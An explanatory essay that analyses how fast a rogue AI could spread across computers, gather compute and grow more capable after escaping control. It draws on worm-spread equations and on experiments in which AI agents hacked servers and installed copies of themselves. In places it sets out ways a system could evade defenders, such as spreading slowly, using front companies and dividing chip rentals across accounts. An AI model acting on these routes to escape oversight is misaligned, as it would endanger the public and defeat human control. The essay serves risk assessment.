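# After an AI system takes over online resources: would catastrophic capability take hours, or months and years?

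## What is being asked, and which clock is meant

AI risk researchers have argued for decades about how much time people would have if an AI system got out of control. Some expect such a system to go from roughly human ability to overwhelming power within hours, while others expect this to take months or years, leaving people chances to notice and intervene. The argument reached a wide public in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (many running copies of a model that act together with little human direction) could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a lasting botnet. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under common control. Amodei thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and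 would keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails. The forecast was prompted by an incident that summer, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Amodei's 6 to 12 months is the wait until such a swarm could exist. In his forecast, he doesn't estimate how long the takeover itself would last, which could be an afternoon or a year. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, wrote that a more capable swarm could seize computers across the internet "within half a year", which leaves out the upper end of Amodei's range and is easily misread as the length of the takeover. Ortutay (2026), writing for the Associated Press in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, more carefully described a possibility that might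 be six to 12 months away.

The world produces more than 100 trillion dollars' worth of goods and services a year, so even 900 billion dollars of damage would be less than one percent of annual output. A botnet that cost the world several hundred billion dollars would be a very expensive disruption that most people would live through. Amodei does speak of "catastrophic damage", but the older argument about speed concerns something much worse. Catastrophic capability means the ability to kill very large numbers of people or to take lasting power away from humanity.

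The question starts roughly where Amodei's scenario ends. Suppose a rogue AI, meaning one that runs where no responsible person can direct it or switch it off, has gained lasting use of many computers, accounts or funds without the consent of those entitled to them. How much longer would it take to gain catastrophic capability? Amodei's condition, that AI becomes more powerful, could be met in two ways. Developers might keep building better models, which the swarm then steals, or the swarm might use what it has seized to improve itself. The essay lists AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI as a separate concern from the Hugging Face incident, and much of the dispute is about whether the two would ever combine in one runaway system.

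### Weights, compute, training and inference

The answer depends on how AI models run. A trained model consists of its weights, a file of numbers that takes up hundreds of gigabytes or more for the strongest models. Anyone with the file and suitable machines can run the model, but running it somewhere new requires copying the file there.

Compute is computing power. People usually measure it by the number of AI chips, the specialised processors in data centres, or by the number of arithmetic operations those chips perform. A home router has very little compute, while the largest data centres have hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

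Training creates or improves a model by running it on an enormous number of examples or practice tasks and adjusting its weights slightly each time. For a leading model, this takes tens of thousands of closely linked chips and lasts weeks or months. Inference uses the finished model to respond to inputs, without changing its weights. Each running instance is called a copy, and many copies can use the same weights at once. Inference takes far less compute than training, although one copy of a very large model may still need a server with several expensive chips.

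With more chips, a system can run more copies, or let each copy work longer on a problem, as soon as the weights are loaded, but improving the weights requires a training run. A system can also do a good deal of damage without moving its weights, since an agent can break into machines on another continent while the model runs in its developer's data centre, where the developer can still switch it off.

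### What "take over" could mean

Security specialists objected to Amodei's forecast within days, and *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collected their reactions. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify called a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible, and expensive, because the internet runs across so many different networks and technologies. Dhamani said the more useful question is "what 'take over' means operationally". Greg Notch of the security firm Expel called the malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent such plots if they don't have to show how the world would reach that point. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel thought that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, since they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson of the software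 firm Ivanti likewise said that thousands of agents making passable decisions at machine speed could cause real disruption.

Dhamani disagrees with Madduluri and Nelson less than it seems. Dhamani is probably right that nobody will control the *entire* internet, but a catastrophe wouldn't require that, and Madduluri and Nelson are talking about partial control. The danger depends on which part is controlled, so three grades of takeover are worth distinguishing.

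The most modest is control of many weak devices, such as cameras, video recorders and home routers. Criminals have managed this for years. 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese explainer on Amodei's warning, describes four botnets that US, German and Canadian authorities moved against on 19 March 2026. The botnets had infected more than 3 million devices in total, and their operators had launched hundreds of thousands of attacks and sold other criminals access to the machines. *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat*, an essay on the hacking ability of recent AI models, estimates that hundreds of millions of embedded devices are at risk once someone finds a flaw.

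Enough such devices sending traffic at once can knock a target offline. Craig Labovitz of the network company Nokia said in TechSpot's *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks*, "Before the concern was websites; now the concern is countries." Botnets are also hard to clear up. After US authorities acted against one large botnet, rivals quickly absorbed up to 95,000 of the freed machines, according to TechSpot. But a camera cannot hold the weights of a large model or run inference on them, so a large model that uses a botnet of cameras has to run somewhere else.

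Control of a useful share of the world's AI chips, meaning enough to run many copies of the system or to train a better one, is a different matter. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, told Ortutay how this might begin. The system might contact a cloud provider and find a way to run on hardware that its developer doesn't control, either as a paying customer or on the account of someone who hasn't noticed. Nobody could then unplug it, and it could hack more hardware or obtain money such as Bitcoin. John Thickstun of Cornell University and Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute both raised the main objection, that suitable hardware is scarce and costly.

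The most serious grade is control of critical systems such as electricity grids, water, transport and banks. The number of machines matters much less here. In 2024 a faulty update from a single cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, with no attacker involved. Ortutay notes that large technology companies can repair their defences fairly fast, but that hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to do the same. Control is also different from destruction. An interviewee in BBC Science Focus' *We could be on the brink of total internet collapse* said that crashing the internet is "not very useful" to anyone who doesn't specifically want it to crash. A rogue AI whose own copies ran on those networks would have another reason to keep them running.

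Control of one grade does not automatically lead to control of another. Hijacking 3 million cameras does not provide any AI chips, and an intruder might reach a water utility from a handful of machines. Amodei's word "botnet" suggests weak devices, while damage in the hundreds of billions would more plausibly come from failures in critical systems. The chips probably matter most if a system is to become *more capable* than it was at the start.

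### Three clocks

People who argue about how long an AI catastrophe would take are often timing different things.

The spread clock runs from the moment a system first acts outside human control until it has lasting use of many machines. On weak devices, this time can be very short. According to 字母榜, Mirai, malicious software from 2016 that used no AI, infected more than 65,000 devices on its first active day and passed 600,000 by November of that year. AI chips are fewer and their owners watch them more closely, so Mirai's figures don't apply to them.

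The ability clock measures how long the system takes to become far more capable than it was when it got out, whether through more copies, better software or new training. Legislators could try to slow this growth directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI again.

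The harm clock measures how long it takes to turn ability into deaths or lasting power in the physical world. Someone or something has to build, grow, ship or break things, and thinking faster shortens only some of that work.

Confusing the clocks leads to bad arguments on both sides. Mirai's first-day figure measures spread, so it is not evidence for a sudden leap in intelligence. The slowness of factories doesn't show that a system would take years to become dangerous in other ways, such as by persuading or paying people who already have the equipment. The three times also can't simply be added together, because a system could begin physical preparations while it was still spreading. If it already had the necessary ability on the day it got out, the ability clock would be zero and the argument about self-improvement would be irrelevant.

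All three come after the wait Amodei was forecasting. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, makes much the same distinction between "timelines", which are about when advanced AI arrives, and "takeoff speeds", which are about what happens afterwards.

### Takeoff and foom

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Foom is the extreme case, in which this takes hours or days because the system improves itself. The word "foom" became common through a long argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who thought a very fast takeoff was plausible, and the economist Robin Hanson, who didn't. Both terms describe the ability clock, so a system that seized a million computers overnight without becoming more capable would not have foomed.

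The most cited classes of takeoff speed come from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) gives them as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one, which leaves weeks unclassified. "Months or years", the usual alternative to foom in current debates, is therefore Bostrom's *moderate* case, though many later writers, including CeSIA, call it slow.

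| Time from human level to far beyond it | Bostrom's term | Term in CeSIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes or hours to days | Fast | Fast, hard or foom |
| Months or years | Moderate | Slow or soft |
| Decades or centuries | Slow | No separate term |

Bostrom's reasoning rests on a simple ratio, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, restates:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

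Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise once AI reached human level, at first because people would invest more. The system itself would supply most of the effort after a later point, the "crossover", and each improvement would then add to the effort behind the next. He also thought recalcitrance would probably fall, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though a slow one remained possible.

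The guide concludes that the argument doesn't hold, mainly because a project might not reach crossover so soon. It gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 percent faster to use. If Google's staff spend about 0.5 percent of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05 percent of its work time, and its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. This is self-improvement, but the effect is too small to cause explosive growth. The feedback becomes strong only when a system supplies most of its own inputs, and Bostrom's chapter gives little reason to think that stage is close to human level. The example is less reassuring than it was, because AI now does a growing share of AI research.

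A takeoff can also be fast without being abrupt. CeSIA distinguishes speed from continuity, which is how closely progress follows its earlier trend. Ability doubles at regular intervals under exponential growth and at ever shorter intervals under hyperbolic growth. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on) never exceeds two years, however many doublings there are. The last stretch of such a curve would look like foom, even though growth had followed a smooth path for more than a year. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, the record of a 2021 debate, contrasts a "soft" takeoff, in which investment and ability ramp up together and the world is already strange before human-level AI arrives, with a "hard" takeoff, in which the arrival of human-level AI is a sudden change of phase.

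Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who defended the soft view in that debate, defines slow takeoff by growth in the world economy rather than by intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, against roughly 3 percent today, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest boom in history. AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output had doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, based on much thinner records, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, so a fast takeoff would be the first such case in about five thousand years.

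The two definitions can give opposite answers about the same events. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect total output. Suppose AI accounts for 0.002 percent of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows at 3 percent. After four years total output is up by about a third, well short of a doubling. In the fifth year alone it more than doubles. The takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though an engineer would have seen five years of regular progress.

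Neither definition specifies when the clock should start. Someone who starts it at a fairly weak "human-level" system will report a longer takeoff than someone who waits for a system that matches people at everything, even if both expect the same events on the same dates. World output has another drawback as a measure of a rogue AI: stolen chips and hidden copies would not appear in economic statistics, and a system could reach catastrophic capability before economic growth changed.

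## How fast a system could spread across connected computers

The time a system would need to spread is easier to study than the other two timescales, because computer worms are well documented. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. Each newly infected machine starts searching for others, so the infection grows faster as it gets larger, until the worm runs short of new machines to infect.

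### The equation for worm spread

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described this growth with the logistic equation, which also describes simple epidemics:

dI/dt = K · I · (1 − I)

In the equation dI/dt = K × I × (1 − I), I is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, between 0 and 1, and t is the time in hours, so dI/dt is how fast that share is rising. K is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine infects per hour at the very start, when almost every target is still clean. The factor 1 − I is the share still uninfected. It slows the spread as it shrinks, because a worm that picks targets at random wastes more and more attempts on machines it has already infected. With K = 2 and a tenth of the machines infected, the share is rising by 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points, an hour.

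At the start, 1 − I is nearly 1, so the number of infected machines doubles about every ln(2)/K, or 0.69/K, hours. Growth is fastest when half the machines are infected, then slows. A worm that starts on one machine takes about ln(N)/K hours to infect half of N machines, so for a given K, a much larger population takes only slightly longer. With K = 1.8, a worm infects half of 359,000 machines in about 7 hours, and half of a population ten times larger in about 8 hours 20 minutes.

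Staniford and his co-authors got this by assuming, for simplicity, that K is the same for every machine, that nobody repairs anything while the worm is spreading, and that an infected machine stays infected.

### Code Red, Slammer and Conficker

The figure of 1.8 comes from Code Red, which spread among web servers running Microsoft software on 19 July 2001. Staniford and colleagues fitted the equation to the rate at which infected machines were probing one site, and the curve matched the data well. Code Red had reached most of the servers it could infect by midnight, when a timer in its code stopped it. It began spreading again on 1 August, with a K of only about 0.7. The code hadn't changed, so owners had probably fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in the meantime. K therefore depends on how common suitable targets are as well as on how effective the worm is. A program that needs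 a rare kind of machine will have a low K, however capable it is.

The Slammer worm spread far faster in January 2003, although Microsoft had published a fix months earlier. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 in all. The equation fits the beginning of the outbreak extremely well, but after about three minutes the copies were sending so much traffic that they clogged the networks and slowed their own spread. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but the congestion alone caused flight cancellations and put cash machines out of action. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, but it had infected almost every machine it could long before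 then.

(Moore and colleagues give Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes, while K = 1.8 implies about 23. Part of the gap is probably a matter of definition. For Slammer they equate seven infections a minute with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, which is how long one machine takes to infect one other. In the logistic equation the doubling time would be about 6 seconds, because every new copy starts work at once. The difference is too small to matter here.)

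Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, took months to infect millions of Windows computers, and its makers released new versions as defenders responded. The clean-up went on for years. The basic equation suits this case badly, since people were repairing some machines while the worm was infecting others. A better version subtracts the repairs:

dI/dt = K · I · (1 − I) − R · I

The removal rate R is the share of infected machines that defenders clean up per hour. If R is larger than K, the worm dies out. If R is smaller, the infection levels off at a share 1 − R/K of the vulnerable machines. With K = 2 and R = 1, that share is half, and it stays there as long as both rates hold.

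### When the thing that spreads is a model

The Slammer worm fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, which a link carrying 100 megabits a second could send in about 32 millionths of a second. The weights of an AI model are vastly larger. A model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up about 60 gigabytes, and the same link would need 80 minutes to send it.

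Besides copying itself, the system has to find a suitable machine, get into it, install the software that runs the model and check that the copy works. Suppose all of this takes four hours and every copy keeps repeating it, so the number of copies doubles every four hours. One copy would become 1,048,576 after 20 doublings, which take 80 hours. There would be only about a thousand copies after 40 hours, and half of the final million would appear in the last four hours.

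This holds only if a million suitable machines exist and the system can get into them, which is doubtful for any model that needs an expensive AI chip.

The strongest models are much bigger than 60 gigabytes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take over four and a half days to cross a 100-megabit link, but only a little over an hour to cross a 10-gigabit link of the kind found in data centres. A model of that size has to run in a data centre, so the longest delays would mostly affect transfers to places where it couldn't run.

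A system also has two ways to avoid sending its weights from machine to machine. If the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights for anyone to download, each new copy can fetch them from a public site. Or the model can stay where it is and send out a small ordinary program that spreads like any other worm and reports back. This could give one AI system control of a great many devices as fast as Code Red or even Slammer spread, but it wouldn't create new copies of the model.

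### Can models copy themselves?

Until recently, tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves to another machine gave them access to that machine, so they did not have to break in. In 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 AI systems this way and found that 11 could set up a working copy of themselves without human help. The smallest of the 11 had 14 billion parameters. With access already provided, copying a model mostly involves moving files, starting programs and fixing errors, which AI agents do every day for legitimate reasons.

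Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, studied whether AI agents could break into a server as well as copy a model onto it (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The researchers gave agents the address of a target server and told them to break in and install a full working copy of a model. They had planted one easily exploited flaw in each target and had put no defences around it. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered questions.

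Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, or 81 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 percent, as did Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on one AI chip. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 percent. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which some models did most of the time. GPT-5.4, for example, refused in 46 of 82 runs. The Claude and GPT models' weights aren't public, so those models installed a Qwen model instead of copying themselves.

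Models often gained full control of the target but failed to produce a working copy. The larger Qwen model gained full control in 64 percent of its runs but produced a working copy in only 19 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control every time but produced a working copy in 16 percent of runs. Its successor, about three months newer, did so in 81 percent of runs on the same task. The difficulty of producing a working copy is not a reliable barrier to spread, because a single model release can mostly remove it.

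Air and colleagues put the time an AI system takes to copy itself to another server at 30 to 60 minutes. In one demonstration, they started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented server in Canada with a single instruction. Without further human involvement, it copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes in total.

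Suppose each attempt takes an hour and a third of them succeed. K is then one-third per hour, and the number of copies doubles about every two hours, faster than the four hours in the example above. But in these tests every attempt had a suitable target waiting. If only one attempt in a hundred reached a machine that had both the right chip and a weakness the agent could use, and a failed attempt still took an hour, the doubling time would be almost nine days. Growing to a million copies would take about six months instead of under two days. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they didn't test this.

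### A worm that works out its own way in

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) comes closer to measuring growth. The researchers built a worm around an open-weight model that runs on a single chip and released it on an isolated network of 33 machines. The network included Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and the researchers had given the machines security weaknesses common in company networks. On average over 15 seven-day runs, the worm gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

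Most of those machines couldn't have run the model themselves. The worm installed the model wherever it found a suitable chip, and its copies on weaker machines sent their queries to the machines that had one. So weak devices such as cameras, which can't hold a large model's weights, can still extend a system's reach as long as some stronger machines in the network run the model.

According to The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks*, the worm took about five days to reach half of the network. Under logistic growth, going from one machine in 33 to half of them in five days means a doubling time of about one day, though this figure is rough because the network is so small. The worm was slow mainly because it made hundreds of calls to the model for each target. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research,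 reports that it detected about 80 percent of the weaknesses, exploited about 53 percent of those, and then copied itself in 88 percent of the remaining cases with the help of ready-made tools. Multiplied together, these rates come to about 37 percent, but the worm did better than that over a week because it could keep trying.

Slammer and Code Red each depended on a single flaw, so anyone who had fixed it was safe. The worm that Guan and colleagues built chose its approach separately for each machine. It also read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Fixing any one flaw would have blocked only one of its ways to spread.

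### Televisions and other cheap devices

In October 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which investigates whether a model could run on poorly protected household devices alone, without any AI chips. Zhou and Freeman expect that such a system would be hard to shut down but would spread slowly, with a doubling time of days.

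In one experiment, the researchers bought 15 television boxes at about 55 dollars each and split a model with 26 billion parameters across them, since no single box had enough memory. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the model ran at 0.39 tokens a second. A token is usually a word or part of one. At that speed, 1,000 tokens take 43 minutes, and a break-in that needed 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take three days. Each further copy of the model would need another 15 boxes.

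In a separate test, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and placed an AI worm on one of them. The worm had to install a working model on all the others. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models small enough for household devices could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

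Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed" because the researchers' own software launched the programs, the instructions explicitly told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps. These facts aren't in dispute, and the researchers themselves describe the results as an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Kurtzer is right that the test provides very little evidence about whether a small model could get into a protected device. But it does suggest that once a model gets in, installing itself won't be an obstacle for much longer.

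In a more modest test, Saxton ran a 1-billion-parameter model at home on the cheap computer that controls the lights. The file was 768 megabytes, which a 100-megabit link can transfer in about a minute. Given a list of three devices it could control, the model issued a command to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. For now, the models that are easiest to copy between computers are too weak to do much once they are running.

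### A network with no planted way in

Planted flaws are the biggest weakness in all of this evidence, but the most recent test has none. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can get through them unaided. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the easier networks, which AISI says it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberate route in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these later OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed.

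Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model broke into a network in all 12 runs. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about 50 dollars of computing. The conditions were still favorable, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The task also did not include copying weights. Even so, it is now hard to argue that AI agents succeed only where researchers have left them an easy way in.

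The tests differ a good deal in what they made easy:

| Test | Weaknesses in the targets | Setting | Instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fudan University | None needed, since the systems had access | Test machines | Copy itself |
| Air and colleagues | One planted flaw each, no defences | Isolated containers, plus four rented servers | Break in and install a copy |
| Guan and colleagues | Planted, of common kinds | Isolated network of 33 machines | Spread |
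| Zhou and Freeman | No login required | Eight simulated devices | Spread |
| AISI | No planted route, but an accidental head start | Simulated company network | Break in, no copying |

In all five tests, people gave the system its goal. Air and colleagues note that AISI's evaluations had found no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by the end of 2025, although measured ability had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years. The tests are therefore evidence of how fast a system could spread if it tried, but not of how likely it is to try.

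The models best at breaking into computers cannot copy themselves freely. GPT-6.2 Astra would first have to steal its own weights from OpenAI. Anyone can copy open-weight models, but these are weaker, and it is uncertain how long that will remain true. AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking tasks in 2025 and that the gap had narrowed by early 2026, but it warned that they might not keep pace with the best models' more recent jumps in ability.

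### Varied networks, visible traffic and defenders

Security specialists have several reasons to doubt that any of this would work at scale. Numa Dhamani's objection, described in the previous section, was that the internet consists of too many different networks and technologies. Variety does protect against a worm that has only one method of attack, and it appears to slow AI agents too. When Air and colleagues used copies of the larger Qwen model to attack further targets with different flaws, the success rate fell from 19 percent to 9 and then 6 percent. But a lower success rate only lowers K, so growth is slower but still exponential. The worm that spread through 33 varied machines also suggests that variety doesn't prevent spread.

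Another objection, which Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* attributes to several experts, is that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious. One of them, Watkins, said that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Mythos couldn't currently replicate because of the resources it needs. The argument about suspicious traffic is strong for ordinary offices, where nobody has a reason to move a 119-gigabyte file, the size of the larger Qwen model. It is weaker for companies that work with AI, which make such transfers all the time and own most of the suitable chips. It hardly applies to homes, where nobody monitors the network.

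In the corrected equation, an infection shrinks if defenders remove the average copy in less than 1/K, which is about 1.4 times the doubling time. They would have to find and remove copies within about six hours on average if the system doubles every four hours, or within a little over four days if it doubles every three days. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If removal took 10 days on average, it would barely slow the faster system. The slower one would still grow, but it would double about every five days instead of every three.

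Ten days may be too pessimistic, because it describes ordinary intrusions, in which the attackers usually try to stay hidden. The June worm did not try to hide. A fast outbreak would also alert everyone within hours, as Slammer did, so a system might spread slowly to last longer. Staniford and colleagues argued in 2002 that a slow and inconspicuous worm could take over more than 10 million machines. No experiment so far has tested a self-copying model against people trying to stop it, so the removal rate is the least certain number in the calculation.

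### How long the spread would take

The table below shows how long growth from one infected machine or copy to a million would take if the doubling time stayed constant and there were always enough machines. Neither of the old worms reached anything like a million machines, so their rows are only extrapolations from their early speed.

| What spreads | Doubling time | From one to a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
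| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 12 hours |
| A 60-gigabyte model, as in the example | 4 hours | 80 hours |
| The June worm, by the rough estimate above | 1 day | 20 days |
| Small models on cheap devices, if "days" means three | 3 days | 60 days |

Control of weak devices could spread within minutes or hours if the AI system directing them runs elsewhere. Worms without AI have already spread this fast, and a system that can find new flaws on its own would have more to exploit. Copies of the model would spread more slowly. Their number could double every few hours where targets are plentiful and undefended, as they were in Palisade's tests. On real networks, where the system has to search for suitable machines and people remove some copies, a doubling time of days seems more likely, and reaching a million copies would then take weeks or months.

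These estimates will probably shorten, since most of the delay came from slow reasoning and failed attempts, and newer models reason faster and fail less often. The supply of machines won't grow nearly as fast. A model that needs an AI chip for each copy could double every four hours and reach about 4,000 copies in two days, but it might then struggle to find another 4,000 chips.

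## How much computing power and money it could gather

A system that can copy itself every few hours soon needs more machines than it has found. It can use machines without their owners' consent, which is free but may not last long, or it can rent them. How large a rogue AI could become therefore depends partly on what its copies could earn and what they would cost to run.

### METR's model of rogue replication

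METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, published the founding analysis of this threat, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, in November 2024. In it, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes describe how the process could unfold. First, a model gets loose because someone steals or publishes its weights, or because it copies itself to outside computers. Agents running on that model then make money and spend it on compute for more copies, which make more money. If people fail to shut the agents down, they could become numerous enough to do serious damage.

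In one estimate, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes calculated that rogue agents would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they had 5 percent of the market for a common email fraud, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier and ask for a payment. Agents that aren't legitimate businesses would have trouble buying or renting chips, but the researchers thought agents could plausibly get around this, for instance through front companies. The researchers found no decisive barrier to a population of agents that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

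A rough calculation gives a similar answer. At 2 dollars an hour for each chip, 300 million dollars a year would rent about 17,000 AI chips around the clock. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, counting only tasks that AI can already do. It compares the number of tokens that AI systems process in a day with the number that a person gets through by reading, thinking and writing. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, at the end of 2025. That is roughly four workers per chip, so 17,000 chips would do the work of about 70,000 people. This method tends to overstate what AI can do, because it treats a token of machine output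 as worth as much as a token of human thought.

METR nevertheless gave rogue replication a lower priority than some other threats, especially AI that speeds up AI research inside its developer. There are good reasons for that ranking. Seventeen thousand chips is about 1 percent of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, so a rogue population of that size would have far less computing power than the developers it competed with. And once a model's weights are outside its developer's control, human criminals can use them too, so the rogue population adds less danger than it would if nobody else had the model.

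Some stages that were speculative in 2024 are less so now. In the tests described in the previous section, models broke into servers and installed working copies there. Criminals already use open models, which no company can withdraw. Sabin reports that Anthropic has seen several switch to them after running into Claude's safeguards. New payment systems let software buy computing power directly. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, so there are many more machines to rent or hijack. But OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, faster than the world total, and a population of rogue AIs would have to grow even faster to catch up.

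### Who owns the chips, and who could cut them off

Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of these were running if a chip takes three months to go from sale to use, or 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 percent of AI compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

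Five companies and one government could in principle deny a rogue AI most of the world's chips, but the owner of a chip often doesn't know much about what is running on it. Cloud companies rent their machines to many customers. Even Anthropic and OpenAI mostly use chips rented from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). A rogue AI that rented 50 chips through a front company would look like any small start-up, but if it rented 17,000 from a single provider, the provider would want to know who such a large customer was. To avoid that scrutiny, the system would have to divide its business among many accounts and providers, and each extra account would give someone another chance to notice.

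The remaining 29 percent of the chips come to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. Their owners include Chinese companies, smaller cloud companies and the developer xAI, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the world total to "Other". Some of the smaller providers ask new customers for very little identification. Determined buyers can also get around American export controls by smuggling chips, which Epoch AI leaves out of its estimates for China. A rogue AI is therefore unlikely to be cut off from chips completely. Keeping it below one or two percent of the world's chips looks much more feasible, because a large share is hard to hide.

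Chips are also in short supply. Epoch AI found that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, probably because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much. A rogue AI would be bidding against some of the best-funded companies in the world. Theft is also harder when chips are scarce, because the owner of a hijacked chip is more likely to have planned to use it that day.

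### The hardware and cost objections

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, considers the scenario "completely unrealistic" for now. He told Ortutay that today's smartest models need massive data centres just to run, and that very little of the world's infrastructure could host them. He also said the fear would seem more realistic if there were even theoretical evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. Guan and colleagues had published such evidence three months earlier, from their experiment with a self-copying worm.

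The point about hardware is stronger. A model with 5 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 5 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 63 of them, or about eight servers with eight chips each, and the model needs more memory to run. No home and few offices have that much hardware, but it would take up only a small part of a data centre. The 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would make up 250,000 such sets. A rogue AI could start with one set, because it wouldn't have to serve millions of customers at once, which is what takes a massive data centre.

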